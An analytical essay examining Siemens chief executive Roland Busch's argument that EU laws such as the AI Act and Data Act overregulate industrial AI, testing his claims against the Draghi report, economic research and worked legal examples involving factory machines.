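# Roland Busch's case against European overregulation of digital technology

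## Roland Busch, Siemens and the EU's digital laws

Roland Busch, the chief executive of the German technology company Siemens, argues that the European Union overregulates digital technology and that its industry is falling behind as a result. In the Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Siemens-Chef zum KI-Wettkampf* (2026), an interview with the news agency dpa, he said that overregulation, especially at EU level, was still the biggest obstacle in the race to lead in artificial intelligence. He mainly criticizes the AI Act and the Data Act. According to Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP*, he has called the Data Act "toxic" for the development of digital business models.

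### Busch and his company

Busch, born in Erlangen in 1964, is a physicist who wrote his doctoral thesis on high-temperature superconductors. His official CV, Siemens' *Roland Busch, Dr. rer. nat* (2024), shows that he has worked for the group since 1994, when he joined as a project head in corporate research. He worked on fuel cells and in 2005 became head of the Asia-Pacific business of Siemens VDO, the group's automotive supplier, in Shanghai. He later ran the mass transit division and corporate strategy, joined the Managing Board in 2011 and became chief executive in February 2021. In Siemens' announcement of the handover, *Leadership succession successfully completed*, his predecessor, Joe Kaeser, said the company needed someone with "a profound grasp of digital technologies".

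Busch knows the engineering he talks about, but he does not speak only for himself. As of October 2024, he sat on the board of the Federation of German Industries and on the management board of ZVEI, the association of German electrical and electronics manufacturers. Both bodies lobby on EU law.

Few of Siemens's products reach consumers. According to Siemens's *Sustainability Statement for fiscal 2025*, its Digital Industries business sells the automation equipment and software that manufacturers use to design their products and run their plants. Smart Infrastructure supplies technology for buildings and power grids. Mobility builds trains and rail infrastructure, mostly for public-sector operators. Siemens also has a financing arm and a majority stake in Siemens Healthineers, a separately listed maker of medical technology.

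In *Five Levers for a Sustainable and Competitive European Union* (2024), its recommendations to the incoming EU institutions, Siemens reported that it had 145,000 employees in the EU, half of its total workforce, and more than 250 subsidiaries across the 27 member states. Customers in the EU brought in about €27 billion in fiscal 2023, more than a third of its global revenue.

Those figures include Healthineers and will shrink. Siemens plans to part with just over half of its Healthineers stake, probably in April or May 2027, according to trend.at's *Siemens setzt nach Rekordjahr neue Ziele* (2026). Selling medical devices is also one of the businesses most affected by the AI Act as adopted, so Siemens will then be somewhat less exposed to the law than it was in 2024.

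### What industrial AI is

Busch's argument is mostly about industrial AI, meaning AI that runs in factories, machines, buildings, grids and transport, rather than AI products for consumers.

Siemens's own electronics plant at Amberg in Bavaria, for example, uses an algorithm to predict whether the solder joints on its circuit boards, on which every board depends, are free of faults. Siemens's *The Amberg Effect* explains that specialists trained the algorithm on production data that reflect the quality of the joints. The model runs on site, and boards that it predicts are free of faults do not need a test at the end of the line. The results also go straight back into production, so the plant can correct a drifting process while it is still running.

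Like most industrial AI, this system would go unnoticed outside the factory. It needs data that only a manufacturer has, and someone who understands soldering. Busch made much the same point in the dpa interview, and added that an AI model may give different outputs for the same input. Consumer products can often tolerate this, but a production line needs a predictable result. He thinks Europe has the hardware, expertise and data to manage this problem. He also thinks industrial AI needs little public money, because German companies will pay for its development themselves and use data they already have. If he is right about that, the rules on who may use machine data matter much more to Siemens than subsidies do.

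Industrial AI is a very wide category, however. In a 2026 appeal, Busch and Christian Klein, the chief executive of the software company SAP, said the next wave of innovation would be in industry, infrastructure and transport, as heise online's *Wake-up call from industry* reports. Those sectors describe where a system operates, not how much harm it could do. A model that checks solder joints and a model that helps to brake a train are both industrial AI, but a mistake by the first ruins a circuit board, while a mistake by the second could kill people. The AI Act sorts systems by risk, so much of the dispute is about whether "industrial" is a useful category for lawmakers.

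### What Siemens has at stake

Siemens has a direct commercial interest in these laws, and it has it in several capacities.

Siemens builds machines that generate data. In *Record Third Quarter*, a speech to the press, chief executive Roland Busch and finance chief Veronika Bienert presented a new locomotive, the Vectron X (Busch and Bienert, 2026). It sends data in near real time, and operators can use that data to maintain it.

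Siemens also sells software that uses such data. In the same speech, Busch described Intelligence Center X, which gathers a customer's data from design, engineering, manufacturing, maintenance and the supply chain into a "knowledge graph", a structured map of how these things relate that AI agents can work on. Another product, the Eigen Engineering Agent, carries out automation engineering tasks. Busch credited it with efficiency gains of up to 50 percent (the company's own figure) and said that hundreds of customers in more than 30 countries had signed on. Revenue from the digital business grew 18 percent in the first nine months of fiscal 2026. Siemens has also expanded this business by acquiring the software makers Altair Engineering and Dotmatics, and it has a partnership with the chip company Nvidia (Gallu and Crook, 2025, *Siemens CEO says Germany has big industrial data set for AI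 push*).

Siemens has relied on other companies for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Its Industrial Copilot, an assistant for automation engineers, processes language with one of OpenAI's GPT models, which Siemens gets through Microsoft's cloud. Busch told dpa that he mostly uses Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini. But Siemens may not remain only a buyer, since it and Microsoft have been developing an "industrial foundation model" meant to work with 3D models, technical drawings and other industrial data.

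These roles give Siemens conflicting interests. As a manufacturer, Siemens loses some control when a law entitles its customers to the data from their machines. As a software seller, it may gain from that law, because a factory owner who can extract data from another company's machines can use them in Siemens's software. When Busch told dpa what he wanted from the EU, he spoke as a manufacturer, asking that the makers of products be able to use product data and that the law protect trade secrets effectively. His account of the Data Act may still be right, but this is a reason to check it against the position of the customers, who have their own interests in the data.

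Siemens supports EU legislation in some areas. In its 2024 recommendations, the company asked for a new European Electrification Act, with a target of 35 percent of final energy use by 2030, and for public procurement that creates demand for sustainable products. Siemens sells electrification equipment, so it would benefit from both. It also wanted stricter and more uniform enforcement of existing rules across the member states. But it listed the Data Act, the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act as burdens on European competitiveness, asked for enough time to comply, and urged the Commission to end the legislative term with fewer rules than it had at the start.

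### The laws in question

All of the laws below are EU regulations, which apply directly in every member state. The dates are the original ones.

**The AI Act**, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights while giving the EU a single set of rules for AI. Business Today's *Siemens And SAP Chiefs Slam EU AI Laws For Hampering Innovation* (2025) describes it as a law that classifies AI systems by risk level and imposes security and transparency requirements. The Act bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring. It sets strict duties for high-risk systems and disclosure duties for some others, such as chatbots, and leaves the many remaining systems mostly alone.

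For a company like Siemens, nearly everything turns on how a system becomes high-risk. There are two routes:

- **Through a product.** The AI system is a safety component of a product that falls under listed EU safety laws, such as those on machinery, lifts or medical devices, or it is itself such a product. In addition, those laws must require an outside body to assess the product before it goes on sale.
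- **Through a use.** The AI system serves a purpose on a separate list. The list includes recruitment, credit scoring and policing, but also safety components in the operation of road traffic and in the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water.

The solder model at Amberg checks quality and has no safety function, so it would most likely fall outside both routes. The product route could well cover an AI system that keeps a robot from hitting a worker.

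The same high-risk rules apply across very different products, and this is deliberate. The TÜV Association, which represents German testing organisations, told heise online that such uniformity is the core of the regulation, and it warned against undermining it. (Its members earn money from testing products, so they have a stake here as well.)

The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which sets duties for the companies that provide them and further duties for those that provide the most powerful models. When Siemens builds a copilot on a GPT model, OpenAI has the provider's duties for that model, including giving technical information to downstream companies such as Siemens.

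The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and was to apply in stages. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. Until the EU amended the Act in 2026, the high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for regulated products.

Busch has complained about the pace of EU lawmaking. A law like the AI Act or the Data Act takes perhaps two years to pass, he said in Südostschweiz's *Siemens-Chef warnt vor zu viel Regulierung bei KI* (2026), and in that time AI models may have advanced six or eight times. The AI Act took longer, entering into force more than three years after the Commission proposed it in April 2021. The proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added those during the negotiations. This supports his point that the law trails the technology, but it also shows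 that the slow procedure gave legislators time to correct the text before it became law.

**The Data Act**, Regulation (EU) 2023/2854, covers data generated by connected products, from cars to factory equipment. Manufacturers could often keep this data to themselves because they controlled the technical access. The Act gives the product's user, whether a company or a private person, the right to access the data and have it passed to someone else, such as an independent repair firm. It also makes switching cloud providers easier. The Act entered into force in January 2024 and has applied since 12 September 2025, but manufacturers had a further year before new products had to make their data accessible by design.

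The Data Act's effect on Siemens depends on whether Siemens is the user of a machine, as its Amberg plant shows. The plant has a machine that cuts circuit boards, and dust from the cutting can jam its spindle. According to the trade fair Hannover Messe, Siemens analyses the machine's data with AI and can anticipate a failure up to 36 hours ahead. Siemens says this saves up to €12,000 a year per machine. Here Siemens is the user, so if another company built the machine, the Data Act gives Siemens a right to the machine's data. When Siemens sells a connected machine, the customer has that right and may take the data to a competing maintenance firm.

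**The Cyber Resilience Act**, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security requirements for hardware and software products with digital elements. It aims to stop companies from selling insecure products and then neglecting them. Manufacturers must build in security from the design stage and deal with vulnerabilities for as long as they support the product. The Act covers much of what Siemens makes, from industrial controllers to engineering software. It entered into force in December 2024. Manufacturers' duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents was to apply from 11 September 2026, and most other provisions from 11 December 2027.

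The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs the processing of personal data. Siemens wanted it reviewed to avoid contradictions with the Data Act. The Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, sets health and safety requirements for machines and was to replace an older directive from 20 January 2027.

The AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act and the Machinery Regulation all follow the EU's New Legislative Framework. Under this model, the law sets essential requirements and the manufacturer shows that the product meets them, sometimes with the help of an outside body. The product then carries the CE mark. In the 2024 recommendations, Siemens called the framework "effective and efficient" and asked only that product-specific laws not repeat or modify requirements that already apply to products generally.

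A single machine can fall into several categories under EU law. A factory robot whose AI stops the arm when a worker comes too close is a machine, a connected product, a product with digital elements and quite possibly a high-risk AI system. If its cameras record recognisable workers, the GDPR applies as well.

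## The argument that regulation holds back European competitiveness

A robot maker that has to comply with five EU laws has higher costs, but it does not follow that such laws explain why Europe's economy trails America's. Busch thinks they are a large part of the reason. Put together from his speeches, essays and interviews, his argument runs like this:

1. Europe is falling behind. "European companies are losing ground to their U.S. and Chinese competitors," Busch told shareholders in *2025 Annual Shareholders’ Meeting of Siemens AG* (2025).
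2. EU rules are a main cause. In April 2025 he wrote in a guest essay, The Economist's *The boss of Siemens on how to re-energise the German economy* (2025), that the EU's regulations "too often hold it back". That July, in a joint interview with SAP's Christian Klein, he called the AI Act one of the key reasons for Europe's lag, as Business Today reported.
3. The EU makes laws too slowly for AI. "We are always lagging behind," he said in August 2026.
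4. Companies therefore invest elsewhere. In April 2026 he said he could not explain to his shareholders why he was investing in "an environment where I'm being held back".

### Draghi's diagnosis

Hardly anyone disputes that Europe is behind. The best-known account is by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, whom the Commission asked to report on the EU's competitiveness. His report was published in September 2024; the German version is the European Commission's *Die Zukunft der europäischen Wettbewerbsfähigkeit* (2024). Draghi writes that real disposable income per head has grown almost twice as much in the United States as in the EU since 2000. He attributes this mainly to slow productivity growth, and the productivity gap mainly to the technology sector. Only four of the world's 50 leading technology companies are European. No EU company founded in the past 50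 years is worth more than €100 billion, whereas all six American companies worth more than €1 trillion were founded in that period. Truth on the Market's *Draghi Report Highlights Why to Be Wary of the ‘Brussels Effect’* (2024) highlights the report's finding that, without the tech sector, EU productivity growth would trail America's by only 0.2 percentage points.

Draghi argues that Europe has enough ideas and ambition, but that inconsistent and restrictive regulation hinders innovative companies at every stage of their growth. Lawfare lists the five mechanisms he describes. Protecting an invention across fragmented national systems is complex and costly. The EU has around 100 tech-focused laws and more than 270 regulators, and many of the laws are precautionary, meaning they dictate business practices in advance to prevent possible harm. Differing national requirements deter digital companies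 from working across borders. Limits on storing and processing data make it harder to assemble large datasets to train AI, and divergent procurement rules raise cloud providers' costs.

The figure of 270 regulators in the *Draghi competitiveness report* (2024) comes from the research firm Cullen International, which added up the agencies that oversee digital networks in all the member states. The average is about ten per country. Draghi used the figure to criticise national regulation of the telecoms and digital sectors because he wanted a more European approach.

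Draghi also names causes that have little to do with digital law. Companies in the EU pay two to three times as much for electricity as American companies, and four to five times as much for natural gas. They also spent €270 billion less than American companies on research and innovation in 2021. Many founders turn to American venture capitalists, and between 2008 and 2021 almost 30 percent of the European start-ups that reached a value of $1 billion moved their headquarters abroad, most of them to the United States. He wants investment in the EU to rise by about 5 percent of GDP, or €750–800 billion a year.

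Busch agrees with much of this. In The Economist he too complained about Europe's fragmented energy market and its shortage of venture capital. German venture capital investment came to 0.09 percent of GDP in 2022, about an eighth of the American level. He also blamed ageing infrastructure and the complacency of German companies. Siemens' *10 Punkte-Plan Industrie der Zukunft* (2025), a list of demands to the next German government, calls for lower electricity and corporate taxes, a single European capital market and fewer rules. But Busch did not cite Draghi in the essay, and their agreement does not show that he endorses Draghi's report. The two also did not reach their views entirely independently, since Draghi lists Siemens among the many companies that gave him input.

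Industry groups and their lobbyists in Brussels gladly took up Draghi's call to cut red tape, according to The Irish Times (2026). One of them was the Federation of German Industries (BDI), on whose board Busch has sat. Its position paper cites Draghi's warnings and then lists digital laws, headed by the AI Act and the Data Act (BDI, 2025).

Two of Busch's figures weaken the argument that EU legislation is to blame. He wrote that regulatory barriers in the EU act like a 45 percent tariff on industrial goods and a 110 percent tariff on services. He gave no source, but the International Monetary Fund had published estimates of about that size in 2024 for trade between member states. Such barriers exist partly because national rules differ, and a common EU regulation is one way to remove them. Without the AI Act, companies might have faced 27 national AI laws.

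In practice, though, member states may add requirements of their own to an EU law, known as gold-plating, and they enforce the GDPR unevenly (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025). Draghi connects these differences with a loss of competitiveness. This is a good argument for Busch's side, but it mostly supports better enforcement, which Siemens has also asked for.

### Did regulation cause the gap?

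The main problem with blaming digital laws is that Europe's slowdown began decades before them. According to *The Constitution of Innovation*, growth in Europe's core economies began to slow around 1980. It has averaged 1.1 percent a year since 1995 and 0.7 percent since 2004, while average income in the United States has kept growing at about 2 percent. The GDPR has applied only since 2018. When Busch blamed the AI Act in July 2025, its bans were in force but its high-risk duties were not, and the Data Act did not yet apply. Neither the AI Act nor the Data Act can have produced the gap that Draghi described in 2024.

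Busch could answer that companies react to laws before those laws take effect, by hiring lawyers, redesigning products and shelving projects. This may well explain some hesitation in 2024 and 2025, but not a slowdown that began decades earlier.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, rejects the causal claim more generally. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), she argues that America leads because Europe lacks a real digital single market and deep capital markets, has bankruptcy laws that are hard on entrepreneurs who fail, and attracts too little foreign talent. *Draghi disappoints on digital* (2024), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, gives regulation a somewhat larger role. It attributes most of the productivity slowdown to Europe's weakness in creating tech companies, deploying digital services and investing in digital research, with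 high compliance costs as one of several additional factors. Even the free-market think tank ECIPE, which wants the EU to change course on digital rules, names insufficient investment as the main reason Europe's tech sector is small in *The Future of European Digital Competitiveness*.

Still, the GDPR offers decent evidence that regulation can do harm. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), by Mert Demirer and colleagues, used records from a large cloud provider to compare European and American firms before and after the law took effect. It estimated that the law led European firms to store 26 percent less data and do 15 percent less processing. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, found that the law drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the arrival of new ones.

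These results lend some support to Busch's complaint in The Economist that industrial data storage and sharing are shrinking in Europe because of restrictive regulation. But they concern a privacy law, and most machine data are not personal. They also do not show how much of the transatlantic gap such effects explain. This evidence supports calling regulation a contributing cause of the gap, but not "one of the key reasons" for it.

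Draghi's figures also cover a different industry from the one Busch is worried about. Europe missed the internet boom and the companies that came out of it, but it is still strong in factory technology. Busch himself said "We are THE leader in Industrial AI" in his November 2025 strategy speech, after Siemens's third consecutive year of record net income. His claim about industrial AI is therefore a forecast that EU rules will make Europe lose a lead it still has. Europe's past failure with consumer internet companies is weak evidence for or against that forecast.

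Busch does not blame the EU for all of Europe's troubles. In the August 2026 interview, Südostschweiz reported, he said that unfair trade practices were not the only reason for Europe's trade problems with China. He said Chinese companies have strong engineers and committed teams, and quickly adopt new technologies such as AI. He warned against using tariffs to protect uncompetitive European companies.

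### Counting laws

People who think the EU overregulates often cite a number from the Draghi report. Between 2019 and 2024 the EU passed around 13,000 acts, while the US Congress produced roughly 3,500 pieces of legislation and 2,000 resolutions, as Silicon Continent's *How Brussels writes so many laws* recounts. The day the report came out, DIGITALEUROPE (2024), a tech industry lobby group, claimed that the EU had introduced "four times as much regulation as the US" since 2019. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, later described the 13,000 as "legislative acts".

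Most of the EU acts counted are decisions and detailed implementing rules, largely from the Commission, on matters such as customs duties and food additives. The European Parliament and the member states' governments passed only a few hundred laws in those years. The comparison leaves out the American equivalent of the implementing rules, which federal agencies issue at a rate of about 3,000 a year. If these were included, the United States would have more acts than the EU, even without the laws of the 50 states. The American figure is also odd, since Congress enacted only about 1,000 public laws in the period. Very few of the acts on either side concern digital technology.

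The number of new legislative proposals has fallen as well as risen. Bruegel's *Simplifying EU law* found that the Commission under Jean-Claude Juncker made about 24 percent fewer proposals than its predecessor. During Ursula von der Leyen's first term, the number rose by 14 percent but remained 13 percent below the level before Juncker. Bruegel suspects that this was due more to the pandemic than to restraint. Complaints about the volume of EU law are also old. Bruegel remarks in another paper that Draghi's passage on the growing regulatory burden could have appeared at any time in the last 25 years.

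A better argument is based on the volume of digital law. According to ECIPE's *Rules Without End*, the EU added 562 pages and 511 articles on data and privacy in less than a decade, and another 271 pages and 247 articles on e-commerce and consumer protection. Page counts are crude, because a long law may be clearer than a short one. But these are at least the laws in dispute, and a small company has to pay someone to read them. More than half of Europe's small and medium-sized companies say regulatory obstacles and administrative burdens are their greatest challenge.

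The EU also legislates a lot because it can do little else. Confrontations Europe's *The EU and its standards* (2025) explains that the member states gave the EU the power to adopt general rules, but not the discretionary powers or large budget of a federal government. The American government can subsidise an industry or place large orders with it, while the EU mostly has to regulate. Companies still bear the cost of complying with these regulations, but repealing them would not by itself give Europe what the American government provides. Draghi wanted more common spending as well as fewer rules.

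### The speed of lawmaking

Busch complains that AI models may advance six or eight times in the two years it takes to pass a law. By the time the law takes effect, he told the newspaper Welt am Sonntag in August 2026, the technology has often moved in a completely different direction. His complaint about the pace of lawmaking would hold even if the EU had very few laws.

His figures imply a new generation of models every three or four months, which is close to the leading developers' current pace. But new models often don't make old rules obsolete, as his argument assumes they do. An AI system that stops a robot arm before it hits a worker is a safety component whatever kind of model it runs on. The Data Act determines who may have a machine's data, and better models don't change that question much.

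Some rules do become outdated. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic calculations, to train it. Legislators chose that threshold with the models of 2023 in mind, but they expected this problem and gave the Commission the power to change the number without a new law.

In *Wie gelingt digitale Transformation und welcher Führungsstil ist notwendig?*, a podcast for the German digital association Bitkom, Busch said he preferred the American model for new technologies, which is to regulate the minimum needed to prevent the biggest problems and then tighten the rules. Siemens similarly recommended in 2024 intervening only where there was a genuine market failure. This approach is attractive when nobody knows yet which risks are real, because a bad rule is hard to get rid of once companies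 have organised themselves around it.

But the speed argument also counts against this approach. If the EU needs two years to pass a law, it may need two years to tighten one, and the models will have advanced another six or eight times while only the minimum rules apply. Busch's best reply is that amendments can be quicker. The Commission proposed changes to the AI Act in November 2025, and the resulting AI Omnibus was in force about eight months later, by the end of July 2026. The change also took strong pressure from industry and governments, and people harmed by an AI system may not be able to exert as much.

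The EU could also make the laws themselves easier to adjust. *EU Regulation and Institutions for Digital Competitiveness* (2025), by CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, recommends evaluating more closely how rules work in practice and making more use of regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. This would address much of Busch's complaint without leaving the first few years largely unregulated.

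### Where Siemens invests

At the Hannover trade fair in April 2026, Busch told Bloomberg that most of Siemens's €1 billion investment in industrial AI would go to the United States because of Europe's regulatory burden (The Star, *Siemens warns EU over restrictive rules*). He also said that Siemens would prioritize the United States and China if the EU did not adapt its rules. The first statement sounds like a plan and the second like a threat, and it is hard to tell how much of the investment Europe would regain by changing the law.

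Busch (2025) had announced the money five months earlier, in *Siemens Enters Next Stage of Growth with Its ONE Tech Company Program*, and did not give regulation as a reason. He promised more than €1 billion for AI over three years, without dividing it between countries. A new AI development centre in Seattle was already growing. He named the United States, China and India as focus countries and gave a commercial reason: "We grow where markets grow." Siemens expected its markets to grow by about 6 percent a year in the United States, nearly 4 percent in China and more than 7 percent in India. Busch (2026) gave shareholders the same explanation in February 2026, in *The Next Stage of Growth*, and called the United States Siemens's biggest market.

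Siemens is also spending heavily in Germany, with €500 million for a campus in Erlangen and €250 million for its train factory in Munich. In the United States it has put nearly $1 billion into production capacity in two years. Little of this is AI spending, so it doesn't show definitively how Siemens will divide the €1 billion. But EU regulation has evidently not driven one of its AI projects out of Bavaria. Siemens and Nvidia have chosen Erlangen as the first site for what Busch calls a factory with an "AI brain", where AI will analyse every process continuously and engineers can test improvements virtually before making them.

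China does not fit the argument well. Its government restricts the transfer of data abroad, yet Siemens is expanding its industrial AI business there, partly with the cloud provider Alibaba, as All About Industries' *Siemens relies on China for industrial artificial intelligence* (2025) reports. A large market apparently makes up for a good deal of regulation. But the government has made exceptions for companies like Siemens, and Busch welcomed the possibility of moving industrial and machine data across borders. He would like the EU to treat such data more leniently too.

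Moving the work abroad would not free Siemens from the AI Act, which covers systems sold in the EU wherever they are developed. The warning makes more sense if it is about where Siemens finds its first customers. Developers improve industrial AI by running it in real plants, so if American manufacturers can adopt a new system a year before European ones, Siemens has a reason to put its engineers near them. The Seattle centre fits that explanation, but it may also be in Seattle simply because the man Busch hired to run it came from Amazon's cloud business, which has its headquarters there.

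## The argument that industrial AI and machine data are regulated wrongly

Digital laws can be a poor fit for factories even if they did not cause Europe's growth gap. At the Hannover fair in April 2026, Busch said the AI Act and the Data Act "miss the mark" because they treat industrial AI like consumer applications, The Star reported. He is making two complaints, which need different evidence. The first is double regulation, because the AI Act adds requirements to products that safety laws already cover. The second is that the Data Act moves much of the control over machine data from manufacturers to their customers.

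### When AI in a machine is high-risk

Article 6(1) of the AI Act, as the European Union (2024) adopted it, sets out when AI in products is high-risk. It usually classifies AI in a machine as high-risk only if the AI is a safety component and machinery law requires a third-party assessment.

The Act defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrate this with household gas appliances. An AI system that makes combustion more efficient has no safety function, but it is still a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide. A system that only schedules the heating is not a safety component, because the worst it can cause is a cold house or a high bill.

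### A robot that stops for people

Suppose a camera system watches the area around a robot arm and stops the arm when someone comes too close. The Commission's draft lists this kind of safe stop as a safety function, so the system is a safety component.

Whether it is high-risk then depends on how the software learns. Annex I of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, lists safety systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning among the products that a third party must assess. The recitals exempt software that cannot learn or evolve. A camera model that keeps learning on the factory floor clearly needs the assessment, and a hand-written program does not. It is less clear whether a model that the manufacturer trains once and then freezes needs it.

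Devices that detect people are also on a second, milder list, whatever software they use. Manufacturers may assess these products themselves if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. In *Simplifying the EU's Digital Rulebook* (2025), the industry federation BDI says it thinks the law does not "require" a third-party assessment in such cases, and complains that discussions of the rules for radio equipment and toys have already made this less clear.

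If the camera system does keep learning, it is high-risk, and Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act apply. Much of what they require is also in the Machinery Regulation:

| Subject | AI Act | Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Risk management throughout the system's life, covering health, safety and fundamental rights | Risk assessment that includes hazards from the machine's intended learning after sale |
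| Records | Automatic event logs, which the provider keeps for at least six months | One year of data on safety-related decisions, and a five-year log of interventions and safety software versions |
| Human control | People must be able to override or stop the system | People must be able to correct the machine at all times, and nothing may prevent it from stopping |
| Faults and attacks | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Control systems that withstand faults and foreseeable attacks |
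| Training data | Relevant and sufficiently representative data, with checks for bias | No comparable specific requirement |

To prevent duplication, Article 8(2) of the AI Act lets the manufacturer build the Act's testing, reporting and documentation into the procedures that the Machinery Regulation already requires. Other articles provide for a single technical file and a single declaration of conformity, and the body that assesses the machine also checks the AI requirements. The robot maker therefore doesn't need two separate approvals.

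But Article 8(2) merges the paperwork and leaves both sets of requirements in place. A single log kept for a year may satisfy both laws, but only if it records the events each law requires, which someone has to check. The BDI adds that the assessment bodies are neither clearly authorised nor equipped to examine the AI requirements, and that manufacturers don't know whether the new AI standards will fit the ones they already use. The high-risk duties for machines were originally due about half a year after the Machinery Regulation, so a manufacturer might have had to revise the same file twice.

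"Double regulation" therefore fairly describes the robot's situation, though the extra work is considerably less than double. The EU has since accepted much of the complaint, and in 2026 it moved AI in machinery mainly under the machinery sector's own rules (Ahmadi and Haas, 2026).

### A model that predicts bearing failure

A milling machine, for example, may have a vibration sensor next to a bearing in its spindle. A model learns which vibrations come before a failure and warns the operator a day or so ahead. If the model misses a coming failure, the spindle seizes and production stops.

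The Commission's draft treats detecting a need for maintenance as a safety function only if neglecting the maintenance could physically harm people or property. Lost production alone does not count, so the high-risk duties would not normally apply to the prediction model. Under the Act as adopted, the companies that supply and use the model would mainly have to make sure their staff understand AI well enough to work with it. The milling machine still needs its ordinary safety assessment, but the model adds little to that assessment.

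The same software could have a safety function on another machine. If the bearing is in a hoist that carries loads over people's heads, a missed warning could kill someone. As with the solder model and the train brake, the label "industrial AI" covers both the harmless case and the dangerous one.

The draft could still worry a cautious manufacturer because, read literally, it could make many maintenance models safety components. A bearing that breaks may wreck the spindle around it, which is damage to property. Most of these models would probably still escape the high-risk category, because the Machinery Regulation's strict list is about protecting people. But working this out takes a lawyer, and about 98 percent of companies in the machinery sector are small or medium-sized.

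Busch is wrong that the AI Act treats industrial AI like consumer applications. The Act classifies AI in products by whether a failure could hurt someone and whether the product already needs outside assessment. Much factory software is not high-risk under this test, although a consumer product can be.

### One machine's data

The milling machine also shows how the Data Act works. Suppose its buyer makes car parts, and the vibration readings go to the machine manufacturer's server.

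The European Union's Data Act requires the seller of a machine to tell the buyer before the sale what data the machine can generate, in what format and roughly how much. It also entitles the buyer to the machine's readings free of charge. These must be as good as the ones the manufacturer gets and, where technically feasible, arrive continuously and in real time. The buyer has no right to what the manufacturer infers from the readings with its own complex algorithms. For example, the buyer can get a machine's vibration data, but not the manufacturer's prediction of when a bearing will fail or the model that made the prediction.

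The buyer can also have the manufacturer send the readings to a third party, such as an independent maintenance firm. This is free for the buyer, but the manufacturer may charge the maintenance firm a reasonable fee, which can include a profit margin unless the firm is small or medium-sized. The largest digital platforms, which the EU has designated as "gatekeepers", may not receive data in this way.

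Vibration readings might reveal how the manufacturer designed the spindle. The Data Act deals with such trade secrets in stages:

1. The manufacturer identifies the secret data and agrees protective measures with the recipient, such as a confidentiality agreement or strict access controls.
2. If they cannot agree, or the recipient breaks the agreement, the manufacturer may withhold or suspend the data. It must give written reasons and notify the authorities.
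3. In exceptional cases, the manufacturer may refuse even though protective measures are in place. It must show that disclosure is highly likely to cause it serious economic damage.

The recipient can challenge a refusal in court, before the authorities or, if the manufacturer agrees, before a dispute settlement body, which has 90 days to decide.

Neither the buyer nor the maintenance firm may use the readings to develop a competing milling machine. If the maintenance firm does, it may have to delete the data, stop selling the machine and pay compensation. But it can develop a competing service, such as its own software for predicting bearing failures. Legislators allowed this because they wanted more competition in repair and software.

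Under Article 4(13), the manufacturer, too, may use non-personal data from the machine only under a contract with the user. To train a model on readings from all its customers' machines, it needs an agreement with each customer. The agreement can be part of the sales contract and can cover improving products and developing new services.

### The chief executives' letters

Busch opposed the Data Act before it became law. In May 2023 he, SAP's Christian Klein and others signed a letter to the Commission, asking it to "pause and rethink" the proposal, according to Fortune's *European tech leaders are speaking out against the new EU Data Act* (2023). Busch was milder in a statement that DigitalEurope (2023) published with the letter, saying he wanted the law to avoid legal uncertainty and protect sensitive data and trade secrets. Stefan Vilsmeier of the medical technology company Brainlab warned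 more bluntly that the proposal would weaken Europe against China by forcing companies to reveal too much about their business.

The final law met some of these objections. Legislators gave manufacturers the right to refuse a request because of serious economic damage, which the Commission's original proposal had not included. But on 4 August 2025, a few weeks after he called the Data Act "toxic" and less than six weeks before it began to apply, Busch signed another letter from chief executives. It asked for a two-year postponement, which the BDI had also demanded in July, and again warned of the danger from competitors.

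Siemens makes that argument most fully in its position paper *The Data Act* (June 2026), where it objects that companies must disclose sensitive data "even to competitors" unless they meet "practically impossible conditions". The claim about competitors is correct. A customer may send the data to a company that competes with the manufacturer in maintenance, including a rival machine builder that offers maintenance. The rival is not allowed to use the data to build its own machines, but the manufacturer would find it hard to prove that one of the rival's engineers had learned something from the vibration readings.

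The second part is exaggerated. A manufacturer has to prove serious economic damage only when it refuses data to a customer or competitor that has accepted the protective measures. Such damage is difficult to prove, and under the recitals the loss must be irreparable. But if a recipient will not accept reasonable measures, the manufacturer can withhold the secret data without proving any damage.

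Siemens also complains that non-EU competitors can freely use product data to train AI while European companies must negotiate for it. Inside the EU this is wrong, because the Data Act applies to every manufacturer that sells connected products there, wherever it has its headquarters. A Chinese company with milling machines in Stuttgart needs the same contracts as a European one. EU law does not require those contracts for data from machines in China, whether the manufacturer is Chinese or European. The disadvantage therefore falls on manufacturers that sell mainly in Europe, whereas Siemens earns most of its revenue outside the EU.

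### Is machine data treated like personal data?

In April 2026 Busch called it "complete nonsense" to handle machine data like personal data, according to The Star. The implication that EU law does this is mostly wrong. Among other things, the GDPR gives people a right to have data about them erased and restricts transfers of that data abroad. The Data Act, which is meant to get more companies to use machine data, has no general equivalent of these rules for data such as vibration readings.

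On one point, though, the Data Act is stricter than the GDPR, as Siemens argues in its paper. A company can often process personal data without a contract or consent if it has a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's. Article 4(13) of the Data Act has no such exception for machine data. If a customer refuses to sign a contract, the manufacturer may not use the readings, even to improve the bearing. It seems odd that the bearing's owner can veto the use of its data when a person sometimes can't veto the use of personal data, although the owner may have good commercial reasons for refusing.

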